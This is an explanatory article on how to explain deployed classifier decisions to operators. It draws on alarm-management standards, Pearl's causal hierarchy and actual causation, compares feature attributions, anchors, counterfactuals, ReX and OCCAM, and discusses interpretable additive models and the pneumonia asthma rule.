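# Causal explanations and intervention mapping for deployed classifier decisions

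## What an operator needs to know when a classifier decides

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case it receives to a category. Banks use classifiers to flag card payments that are probably fraudulent, hospitals to flag patients who may be getting worse, factories to flag pumps that are likely to fail, and social networks to flag posts that may break their rules. Developers usually build a classifier with machine learning, by fitting the program to many past cases whose categories they know, and deploy it once its outputs match those categories well enough. For each new case, the classifier typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and if the score passes a threshold, a flag appears on an operator's screen.

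The operator is the person who reads the classifier's output and acts on it, such as a fraud analyst, nurse or control-room worker. European Union law uses the word more widely. The decision subject is the person the classifier decides about, such as a customer whose payment the bank has held up, so there is no decision subject when the decision is about a pump.

Many deployed classifiers are black boxes. People can see the inputs and outputs but not how the classifier gets from one to the other, either because a vendor keeps this secret or because it involves millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make up for this. Much of it produces post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training without changing the classifier. The most common kind is the feature attribution, a score for each input that measures how much it contributed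 to one output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. An analyst reviewing a flagged payment might see that the amount added 0.31 to the fraud score, the country 0.22 and the hour of the day 0.05. How useful these scores are depends on who is reading them and what they have to do next.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, group the people who want explanations by what they know and what they want. Developers know the technology well and the domain poorly, and they want to find and fix faults in the model. Operators such as doctors and bankers know their field but usually know little about machine learning, and they want help with an immediate decision. Decision subjects may know little about either, and want to understand a decision or contest it. Auditors and compliance officers check for fairness, robustness and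 compliance with the rules. Regulators belong in the same group, and what they want can conflict with what everyone else wants. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors may demand rigorous, formal documentation, while end users look for simplicity. Legal disclosure requirements are a separate matter.

Papers disagree somewhat about what operators ask. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) assigns them mainly questions about what a system is doing, and leaves questions about why to decision subjects and others. That fits a clerk who enters data and reads off results better than it fits a nurse. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) seems more accurate in saying that users need explanations to decide whether and how to act on an output, and sometimes to justify the action afterwards. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) points out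 that facility managers, for example, are legally responsible for safety and comfort, so they have to understand why an automatic system did something, override it if necessary, and account for failures to tenants or regulators. A plain-language summary is enough for the tenants.

Most explanations have gone to developers. Interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single outputs, which they used to audit models before release. Two papers from 2026 describe explanations that still don't fit operators' work. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of factory systems, describes a monitor that estimates workers' fatigue from wearable sensors. Its developers used SHAP to find the strongest predictors, chest movement and maximum heart rate, and built a dashboard showing physiological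 signs and a running fatigue score. The dashboard gave schedulers no way to turn this information into an instruction for a particular workstation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that explanations in computer security often come in formats that don't match the concepts analysts work with.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined systems that recommend drug doses or place students in courses. They found 12 kinds of information that participants wanted and 60 actions they would take with it. The variables behind the output were only one of the 12. Participants most often mentioned cross-references, meaning practice guidelines, research papers or state standards to check the output against. They also wanted to know the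 consequences for the patient or student, whom to call for help, and how soon they would get an answer (one doctor would allow 20 minutes for a medical question). The actions they mentioned were mostly changes in their own thinking (about 2,190 mentions), compared with 270 mentions of actions in the outside world and 200 of actions within the system. The sample was small and the screen was a mock-up, so the findings cover only what these participants expected to do.

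For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following a team in Trondheim, Norway, whose classifier estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers expected the clinicians to ask about its inner workings, but they did not. When the classifier gave a risk of 1% for an infant who slightly worried the specialist, she asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The team then drew a graph of the risk for each five-second window, and the clinicians replayed the windows where it rose. For the eighth of nine infants, the classifier gave 76%, although the clinicians had judged the risk low. The specialist watched the video again and did a further movement test, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the condition, but they decided to keep a closer watch.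 Only three clinicians took part, they saw each prediction after settling the infant's treatment, and nobody measured whether their judgments improved, which would take a controlled trial. Still, they asked for a way to check the output against their own expertise, which a feature attribution does not obviously provide.

### How alarm engineers solved a similar problem

Operators in refineries, chemical plants and power stations had to act on automatic signals long before machine learning, and engineers in those industries have worked out in more detail than anyone else what those operators need. The main standard is ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) published in 2009 and revised in 2016. Its international counterpart is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), now in its second edition.

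The method rests on a definition from *How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program* (2020) by Dunn and Sands, two engineers who co-chair the committee behind ISA-18.2. An alarm is an audible or visible signal of an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A signal that calls for no response is therefore not an alarm, and engineers should take it out of the alarm system. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, applies the same test in *Why is alarm management an issue?*: every alarm should have a defined response, and should come early enough for the operator to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse.

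Engineers call the sorting process rationalization. According to ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016), a team compares each existing or proposed alarm with the plant's criteria and records the setpoint, cause, consequence and operator action for each one that passes. A supplier's guide, Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, adds "confirmation" between cause and corrective action so the operator can check that the condition is real. The results go into a response procedure that the operator can call up when the alarm sounds. The consultancy exida lists nine items that the procedure should contain under the standards, and the invented entry below follows that list, with confirmation added. It concerns a pump that draws cooling water through a strainer, a coarse filter that keeps out debris. If the pressure at the pump's inlet drops too far, the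 water boils into bubbles that damage the pump as they collapse, a process called cavitation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tag and description | PT-204, suction pressure of cooling-water pump |
| Type and setpoint | Low; below 0.6 bar |
| Potential causes | Clogged strainer; inlet valve partly closed; faulty pressure transmitter |
| Confirmation | Read the local gauge at the inlet; listen for the rattle of cavitation |
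| Consequence of inaction | Damage to the pump, then loss of cooling |
| Operator action | Switch to the clean strainer; if pressure does not recover, start the standby pump |
| Allowable response time | 10 minutes |
| Class | Equipment protection |

An operator on a first night shift could act sensibly on this information. Only one line of it explains how the alarm works.

The method can fail in practice. British human factors regulators, in a conference abstract from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, report that their inspections often turn up misread alarms and uncertainty about the required action. One of the two ISA co-chairs has seen reportable incidents after a well-known contractor, in the pair's words, "rationalized critical alarms out of existence". But the list of items is sound, and a classifier's flag resembles an alarm in the respect that matters, since a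 person has to respond to it in time. Put as questions, the entry becomes:

- What condition is this?
- How sure is the system?
- What produced it?
- What can I do?
- How long have I got?
- When should I distrust the flag?

Only the second question has no line in the table. A pressure alarm depends on whether the reading is below 0.6 bar, but a classifier's score comes in degrees. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance only if somebody has checked that about 80% of cases with that score turn out to be real. The last question corresponds to the confirmation line, and it matters more for a classifier than for a simple alarm because the ways a learned program can go wrong are harder to list beforehand.

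A larger difference is that the pump alarm monitors one quantity with a handful of causes, so an engineer can write its entry years in advance. A fraud classifier may raise the same flag for a stolen card, a family holiday or a mistyped address, each through a different combination of inputs, so nobody can write one entry that covers them all. A person or procedure has to fill in the causes and the action for each case.

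### Two meanings of "why"

The question "what produced it?" is ambiguous. Suppose a classifier now monitors the pump and has learned to rely mainly on the suction-pressure reading. It flags cavitation with a score of 0.93, and a feature attribution assigns nearly all of the score to low suction pressure. The operator switches strainers, but nothing improves. The old strainer was clean and the pump was running normally; the pressure transmitter had drifted and was reading low.

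The attribution was correct, since the low reading did produce the flag. But it was wrong as an account of the pump, and the operator could not have spotted the error from the attribution alone, because a clogged strainer would have led to the same reading and so to much the same score and attribution. The operator needed to know what was causing the low reading, which the reason for the flag did not explain.

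Alarm engineers deal with this by treating instruments as things that can fail too. A rationalization entry from the oil company BP covers a gas detector that uses a beam of light. The alarm means that the detector is not working because an object is in the beam. If the alarm is missed, gas may build up undetected, so the control room should send a field operator to investigate. SINTEF's *Principles for alarm systems design* uses the general term "signal validation" for checking that the information from a signal is trustworthy. Such checks draw on knowledge of the plant that a classifier's calculation may not include.

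Beckers (2022) names the two answers in *Causal Explanations and XAI*. A model explanation explains why the classifier gave this output for this input. An action-guiding explanation correctly states what would happen in the world if someone acted on a named factor. In his example, a bank grants a loan when the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000, and customers with savings above a million rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, and a classifier trained on the bank's records might well learn to predict loans from boxes. "Because you have a safety deposit box" would then be a fair model explanation, but it would be useless as advice because renting a box does not increase anyone's savings. "Get your savings to 45,001" is action-guiding, because five times that amount exceeds 225,000 whatever the applicant's income.

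Even a true causal statement can mislead someone who acts on it. For example, an applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, so the bank grants the loan. An applicant who hears only that this income and deposit are sufficient might spend 20,000 of the savings before applying. The total would then fall to 150,000, and the bank would refuse. Beckers concludes that an explanation must also name the variables that nobody may change in the meantime. For the pump, the advice to switch strainers holds only as long as nobody closes the inlet valve.

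Feature attributions, on this account, suit people who want to understand or audit the model, which may be why developers have found more use for them than operators have. An operator who knows that a flag rests almost entirely on one transmitter does have a good reason to read the local gauge. But this only helps the operator judge whether to distrust the flag, not decide what to do about the pump. Beckers argues that the second decision requires a causal model of the system the classifier makes predictions about. He assumes perfect knowledge of such a model in his analysis, but concedes that complete ones are very hard to obtain.

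### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The strongest kind of answer to "why is this happening?" is a mechanism-level reason, which states the intermediate steps that produced a result precisely enough to predict what changing a step would do. In the pump, for example, debris clogs the strainer, the pressure behind it falls, the water boils, and the collapsing bubbles pit the metal. The idea comes from the philosophy of science. *Mechanisms in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) describes a mechanism as explaining the behaviour of a whole by the organization and activities of its components. An operator can ask for a mechanism-level reason about the pump or about the classifier, whose intermediate steps are calculations.

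A structural causal model writes such steps down as equations. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, it has four parts: background variables that factors outside the model determine, variables that the model itself determines, a function for each of the latter that computes it from the others, and a probability distribution over the background variables. A toy version for the pump needs two background variables, whether debris has clogged the strainer and whether the transmitter has failed, and three equations:

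- low pressure = clogged strainer
- low reading = low pressure or failed transmitter
- cavitation = low pressure

Each equation works like an instruction in which the right-hand side produces the left. The classifier raises its flag whenever the reading is low. Suppose that in 10,000 operating hours the strainer is clogged for 800 hours and the transmitter is faulty for 200, independently, so both problems are present for 16 hours.

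The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question that one can ask of such a model. Questions at the lowest level, observation, are about what to believe given what one sees. The reading is low in 984 of the 10,000 hours, and the pump is cavitating in 800 of those, so the probability of cavitation given a flag is about 81%. In the remaining 9,016 hours the reading is normal and the pump never cavitates. A classifier can learn all this from the plant's records, without any equations.

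An intervention, by contrast, sets a variable to a value by acting on it. It is written do(X = x), and in the model it replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose a technician rigs the transmitter so that it always reads normal. In the records, a normal reading always went with a healthy pump, but the pump will still cavitate for 800 hours in every 10,000 because the reading does not influence it. If the technician instead keeps the actual pressure up, the cavitation stops.

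The third level is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in the same case had something been different. Last night the flag came up, the operator did nothing and the pump cavitated. Switching strainers would have prevented this, because in this model cavitation occurs only when the strainer is clogged. The night before, the same flag came up and the pump ran smoothly, so the strainer was clean and switching would have changed nothing. The answers differ even though the flags were identical, because a counterfactual question takes account of what actually happened in each case.

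"How sure is the system?" is a question for the first level, while "What can I do?" belongs to at least the second. Beckers places the latter on the third level whenever the operator is trying to change something already observed. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level are not enough to answer questions at a higher one. An operator therefore cannot determine from a longer log of flags and outcomes alone whether to switch the strainer or repair the transmitter. That decision also requires knowledge of what influences what, though a partial diagram is often enough.

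The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the three-way division, arguing that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, so the upper two levels are not clearly separate. Pearl has replied that they differ in a strong technical sense. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reviews the exchange, also questions the boundary, and draws it in a different place. For an operator, the two levels differ in at least one practical way. A plant could test a claim about interventions by switching strainers on a random half of flagged nights and counting the results, but it can't test a counterfactual claim about last night by experiment, because last night can't be repeated.

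Researchers disagree about where an operator's answers should come from. Some think a black-box classifier can be explained well enough by querying it from outside. Others think organizations should deploy classifiers whose workings people can understand directly. A third group thinks reasons can come from the network's internals or from explanations it generates. A fourth view is that explanation requires a model of the situation itself, which estimates the state of the pump, patient or account, attributes that state to causes, and links those causes to actions.

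## The view that a black-box classifier can be explained from outside

A bank that licenses a fraud classifier may only be able to query it through the vendor's server. The bank can submit a payment and read the score, then change one detail and submit it again. Many researchers think such queries are enough to explain a classifier's decisions. People outside the vendor often have no other form of access. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) describes query-only access as the norm for deployed image classifiers.

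Explaining a classifier from outside does not reduce its accuracy, so a hospital can buy whichever one predicts best, and vendors can keep their code secret. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that networks in health care are often proprietary, which rules out methods that inspect their internals. The same method also works on every kind of classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that developers can therefore compare explanations of two quite different classifiers, and need no new method when they switch to a better one.

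The best argument, though, is that a query is a real experiment. Doctors testing whether a drug works have to randomize patients, since sicker patients may otherwise get the drug more often. An analyst who wants to know whether the country raised a fraud score can change the country, hold every other input fixed and read the new score. In the notation of structural causal models, this intervention on the classifier is do(country = x). The analyst can even answer counterfactual questions. Although last night at the pump can't be repeated, an analyst who stored the inputs can rerun the classifier on them with one value changed. If the classifier is deterministic, the output is what it would have produced last night.

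### LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, approximates the classifier near one case with a simple formula. It works in five steps:

1. Describe the case by parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of an email or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed.
3. Send every copy to the classifier and record the score.
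4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks the less it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the scores from which parts are present, using only a handful of parts and letting the heavily weighted copies count most.

The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. If a classifier labels a patient as having flu, sneezing and headache might have positive coefficients and the absence of fatigue a negative one. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried LIME on a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who sees this knows not to expect 94% accuracy on messages from other sources.

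A linear formula over parts cannot express every reason for a decision. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch of the image explains the label. The formula may also fit badly if the classifier's response is highly nonlinear even near the case, though the user can measure the fit on the altered copies.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the classifier's score as the winnings. Start with the average score over all cases, reveal this case's features one at a time, and note how far each one moves the expected score. The size of the move can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

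φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties. The scores sum to the gap between this output and the average, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the classifier changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these properties, but Lundberg and Lee derived other weights, Kernel SHAP, that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. The number of sets of features doubles with every added feature, so in practice software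 samples them.

An anchor is a short if-then rule that explains a classifier's decision in one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also developed LIME, introduced anchors in 2018. A program holds some of the case's features fixed and varies the rest at random. If the output stays the same in at least, say, 95% of trials, the fixed features form an anchor. Among the rules that pass, the program searches for the one that applies to the most cases.

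A nearest counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that produces a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, consider using it to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. An applicant might learn that they would have got the loan with an income of 45,000 instead of 38,000. Somebody has to choose how to measure the size of a change, because the classifier doesn't determine whether 7,000 more in income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment. Recourse is the separate problem of whether the applicant can act on the answer.

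### One payment and two classifiers

An invented example shows how these methods differ. A payment goes from a device the customer has never used to a payee the customer has never paid. Each feature is present in 10% of payments, independently of the other. One classifier flags a payment only when both features are present, and another flags it when at least one is, so both classifiers flag this payment.

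The first classifier flags 1% of all payments, so its average output is 0.01. Learning that the device is new raises the expected output to 0.1, a gain of 0.09. If the analyst already knows that the payee is new, learning that the device is new raises the expected output from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 0.9. The two gains average 0.495, and by symmetry the average gain for the payee is the same.

The second classifier flags 19% of payments. A new device is enough for a flag, so learning about it first raises the probability of a flag by 0.81, while learning about it second adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets the average, 0.405.

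The two sets of scores are similar, but the classifiers respond differently to the same change. Suppose the customer phones to say that the device is an old one the bank failed to recognize. Correcting that entry clears the first classifier's flag but not the second's. An analyst could not work this out from 0.495 and 0.405 alone, and other researchers have proved more general limits on what attributions reveal.

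The theory of actual causes separates the two cases. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed it to say when one particular event caused another, and Chockler and colleagues use Halpern's 2015 version. A set of factors is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The factors and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the factors would have removed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
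- No smaller part of the set would have been enough.

Factors can also differ in how responsible they are for an outcome. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's degree of responsibility. In the current version, this is 1 divided by the smallest possible total of factors in the cause and variables held fixed. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, one switched vote would reverse the result, so each winning vote has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, six voters would have to switch, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

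For the classifier that requires both features, the new device alone is an actual cause of the flag and has responsibility 1. For the classifier that requires only one, the pair is the actual cause, and each feature has responsibility 1/2.

| | Flags only if both are present | Flags if either is present |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of each feature | 0.495 | 0.405 |
| Smallest anchor | Both features together | Either feature alone |
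| Nearest change that clears the flag | Remove either feature | Remove both features |
| Responsibility of each feature | 1 | 1/2 |

The anchor shows what is enough to keep the flag, and the nearest counterfactual shows what is enough to remove it. An analyst who has only one of them can easily mistake it for the other.

### Covering parts of an image

An image has tens of thousands of pixels, and changing one rarely changes the classifier's label. Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, looks for a smallest set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the original label when the rest are covered. Finding such a set exactly is intractable in general, so ReX approximates it.

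ReX first cuts the image at random into four rectangles and queries the classifier with each combination of them covered. It uses the results to compute a responsibility for each rectangle. It then cuts the important rectangles into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles produce the original label only together, it keeps one visible while dividing the other. The cutting stops when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility. Because the result depends on where the first cuts fell, ReX starts over 20 times by default and averages the results into a map. Finally, it uncovers pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus".

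The paper is inconsistent about what the map measures. Its description of the algorithm starts from the full image, as in the payment example, but its formal definition starts from a covered image and divides 1 by the number of pieces in the smallest sufficient set. That definition would give each feature 1/2 when the classifier needs both and 1 when either one is enough. The numbers on the map are therefore hard to interpret. The final set of pixels is better supported, because ReX checks it directly against the classifier.

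Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on three image networks and four collections of images. They ranked each image's pixels with each tool and uncovered the pixels in that order until the original label returned. The table gives the average share of the image they had to uncover on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. RISE covers random patches, and Grad-CAM, unlike the others, uses the network's internal layers.

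| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |

ReX took about six seconds per image. In another test, the team pasted patches over parts of photographs without changing the label. On ResNet50, 97% of ReX's chosen pixels lay outside the patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

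These results show that a tool with no inside access can match or beat one that has it. They also favour ReX somewhat, because it looks for a small sufficient region and the other tools were designed to do something else. ReX's lead is less clear on other measures. With ViT, for instance, LIME's ranking restored the classifier's confidence faster than ReX's did. None of the measures tests whether seeing 3% of an image helps a person understand the decision.

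A small sufficient region can also poorly reflect what the classifier used. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of region. A sufficient region gives the original label when everything else is covered. A necessary region changes the label when it alone is covered. A complete region does both, and a "1-complete" region also reproduces the classifier's original confidence. In the paper's tests, ReX's sufficient regions took up about 4% of the image, but its 1-complete regions took up about 53%. For LIME the figures were 14% and 54%.

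ResNet50 recognizes a washbasin in one of their photographs with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient region is tiny and yields the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, and reproducing the 0.6 takes 82% of the image. In another photograph, the sufficient region covers at most a few dozen square millimetres of a ladybird. Uncovering just 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changes the label from "ladybug" to a kind of newt, although the classifier labels the whole image "ladybug". In both cases, an operator who took the sufficient region for the classifier's whole reason would be badly wrong.

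### Removing and changing whole concepts

Pixels are awkward units for explaining a classifier's decision, and covering them produces unrealistic images. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, illustrate the problem with a loan applicant who is told that a negative number of late payments would have helped, which is impossible. They train a second model that can vary an image while keeping it realistic, and look for variations that change the classifier's output. The method needs the gradient (how the output changes with tiny changes in each input), which a vendor's server may not reveal.

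OCCAM only needs to query the classifier. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts in an image, such as a beak or feathers. A second program outlines each one, and a third replaces it with plausible background. OCCAM measures each concept's contribution as the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence. It then pools the results from many images so that a user can ask what the classifier generally relies on.

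Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which requires access to the network's internals, on 15,380 images for each of three networks. OCCAM found at least one concept it could remove in 99.6% of images, against 82.0% for CE-FAM. Removing the most influential concept cut confidence by an average of 94% to 96% with OCCAM and 84% to 88% with CE-FAM. OCCAM's outlines matched human-marked objects less often than CE-FAM's on ResNet50 (68% against 74%) and ViT (66% against 78%), but more often on ResNet18 (68% against 53%).

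The large drops are less impressive than they look. In a summary of what one network uses to recognize macaws, the concepts with the largest effects included "macaw" and "parrot", while beak and eye had very little effect. Any competent classifier should stop recognizing a macaw once it has been painted out, so the method is more informative when the concept is not the object itself. For volleyball, several classifiers depended on hair, and two of them on smiling faces, which a developer would want to know before release.

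Removing a concept is a crude change, and some concepts affect others. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) handle this with a structural causal model of the concepts. They measure the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a feature would change the label, among cases that lack the feature and have a given label. They applied it to a classifier that predicts whether a person is young from photographs of celebrities. For people labelled young, adding grey hair would change the label with probability 0.318, and adding glasses with probability 0.002. The figure for grey hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women, a difference an auditor might well want to investigate.

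The causal model matters when one concept influences another. One test used photographs of young women without makeup whom a second classifier had labelled unattractive. Adding makeup changed the label with probability 0.410 when the causal model let makeup alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 when it treated all the concepts as independent. But the method requires someone to supply that model. Bjøru and colleagues learned theirs partly from data, using a language model to set the direction of the causal arrows. They also needed an image generator, and they concede that its poor pictures of grey hair may have contributed to some of the changed labels.

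### What kind of cause a query finds

When these methods work, they find causes of the output. ReX treats the whole network as a single step from pixels to label, and LIME, SHAP and anchors likewise use only inputs and outputs. The results can be true causal statements about the classifier, but they are not mechanism-level reasons because they don't describe the steps in between.

Causal claims about a classifier also depend on what the analyst substitutes for the original value. "The country caused the flag" means that the classifier would not have raised the flag for some other country, and whether this is true may depend on which country the analyst tries. In an image, covering a region with black is a different experiment from covering it with part of another photograph.

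SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, does not always describe an experiment, because v(S) is the expected output among observed cases that share the known features. Suppose a classifier uses only the device, and in the bank's records new devices and new payees always occur together, each in 10% of payments. For a payment with both, device and payee each score 0.45, even though the classifier does not use the payee. The usual shortcut fills in the unknown features as if they were independent, and it gives the device 0.9 and the payee 0. These scores describe the classifier correctly, but computing them requires running it on payments of a kind that never occurs.

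Changing one input at a time suits images, as Chockler and colleagues argue, because covering one pixel leaves the others unchanged. It suits records of customers and machines less well. A customer who moves abroad also changes currency, time zone and shops, so a query that alters only the country shows how the classifier would respond to an edited record, but not what would happen if the customer moved.

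Likewise, the pump's low reading is an actual cause of the flag, with responsibility 1, whether debris has clogged the strainer or the transmitter has drifted.

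## The view that the classifier itself should be readable

An organization that chooses its own classifier can use a model simple enough for people to follow the whole calculation from inputs to score, instead of deploying a black box and then explaining it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

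She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that imitates the black box, as LIME's linear formula does near one case. Such a model must sometimes be wrong about the original, because if it always agreed, it could replace the black box. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and an operator looking at one flag cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong for that flag. She concludes that high-stakes decisions need models whose own computation is the explanation.

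An imitation can also get the right outputs from the wrong inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that race had weight in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. It seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear imitation could give race a weight that it doesn't have in the original.

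Her alternative is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person:

- is male and aged 18 to 20;
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences; or
- has more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It is about as accurate on these data as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. A judge can see at once that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know this.

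The argument is strongest against imitations of the classifier. It is weaker against explanations that report a direct test of the classifier, such as a nearest counterfactual, because anyone can confirm them by rerunning it. These explanations are incomplete rather than wrong, but Rudin objects to incomplete explanations too, because a map of the important parts of a photograph can look much the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". She concedes that readable models have drawbacks. Finding the best short model is computationally hard, many organizations have no analysts who can do it, and vendors would find it hard to charge per use for a model with only three rules.

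### Models that add up a score

Three rules are too few for many problems. An additive model is more flexible but still readable. It gives each feature its own curve, reads one number off each curve, and adds the numbers to a baseline:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The score is in log-odds, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Adding one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The curves can bend, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb, which a linear model cannot represent. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, which they plot as heat maps.

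*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research, as the leading model of this kind. It descends from the method that Caruana, Lou and colleagues applied to hospital records in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their program builds each curve out of many small decision trees. It then checks which pairs of features would explain the remaining errors and keeps the most useful ones. For 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features each, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model had 56 terms in all.

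The table gives a worked example for an invented patient. The baseline and the contributions of age and temperature roughly follow the published model. The size of the asthma contribution is made up, and all other terms are set to zero.

| Term | Contribution | Score so far | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Temperature 41.6 °C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
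| History of asthma | −0.30 | −1.15 | 24% |

The classifier calculates its score directly from these contributions, so unlike SHAP values, they don't require averaging over feature orders. Pair terms also help distinguish the two payment classifiers whose SHAP values barely differed. A two-by-two table of device against payee would have one high cell for the classifier that requires both features and three for the classifier that requires at least one.

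### The asthma rule

The minus sign in the last row comes from a real project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.) But a less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

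The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and chose logistic regression instead. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but had no way to find out what else in the networks needed fixing.

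Caruana and colleagues later found that their additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients get care sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, suggests that the old neural networks had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had found no such rule. This is good evidence for readable models. A doctor can go through the additive model's 56 terms and object to the strange ones without knowing any machine learning.

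But the additive model learned the asthma pattern as readily as the others did. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers that needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die under the usual care, which is an observational question. A hospital deciding whom to send home is considering an intervention, so it needs to know what will happen if it changes the care. Being able to read the model doesn't make its observational predictions answer the hospital's question.

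The same group also modeled hospital readmissions. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning within 30 days, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including several for cancer and one for nausea from chemotherapy. Nobody would take this as a reason to stop the drugs. Caruana and colleagues say that their models rest on correlation, that the curves can change when developers add or remove other features, and that experts have to work out the causes.

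Repairing a readable model also requires outside knowledge. A developer can set the asthma term to zero, which puts the invented patient back at 30%, or to +0.30, which gives 37%. The developer can't tell from the hospital's records which is right, because they include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment.

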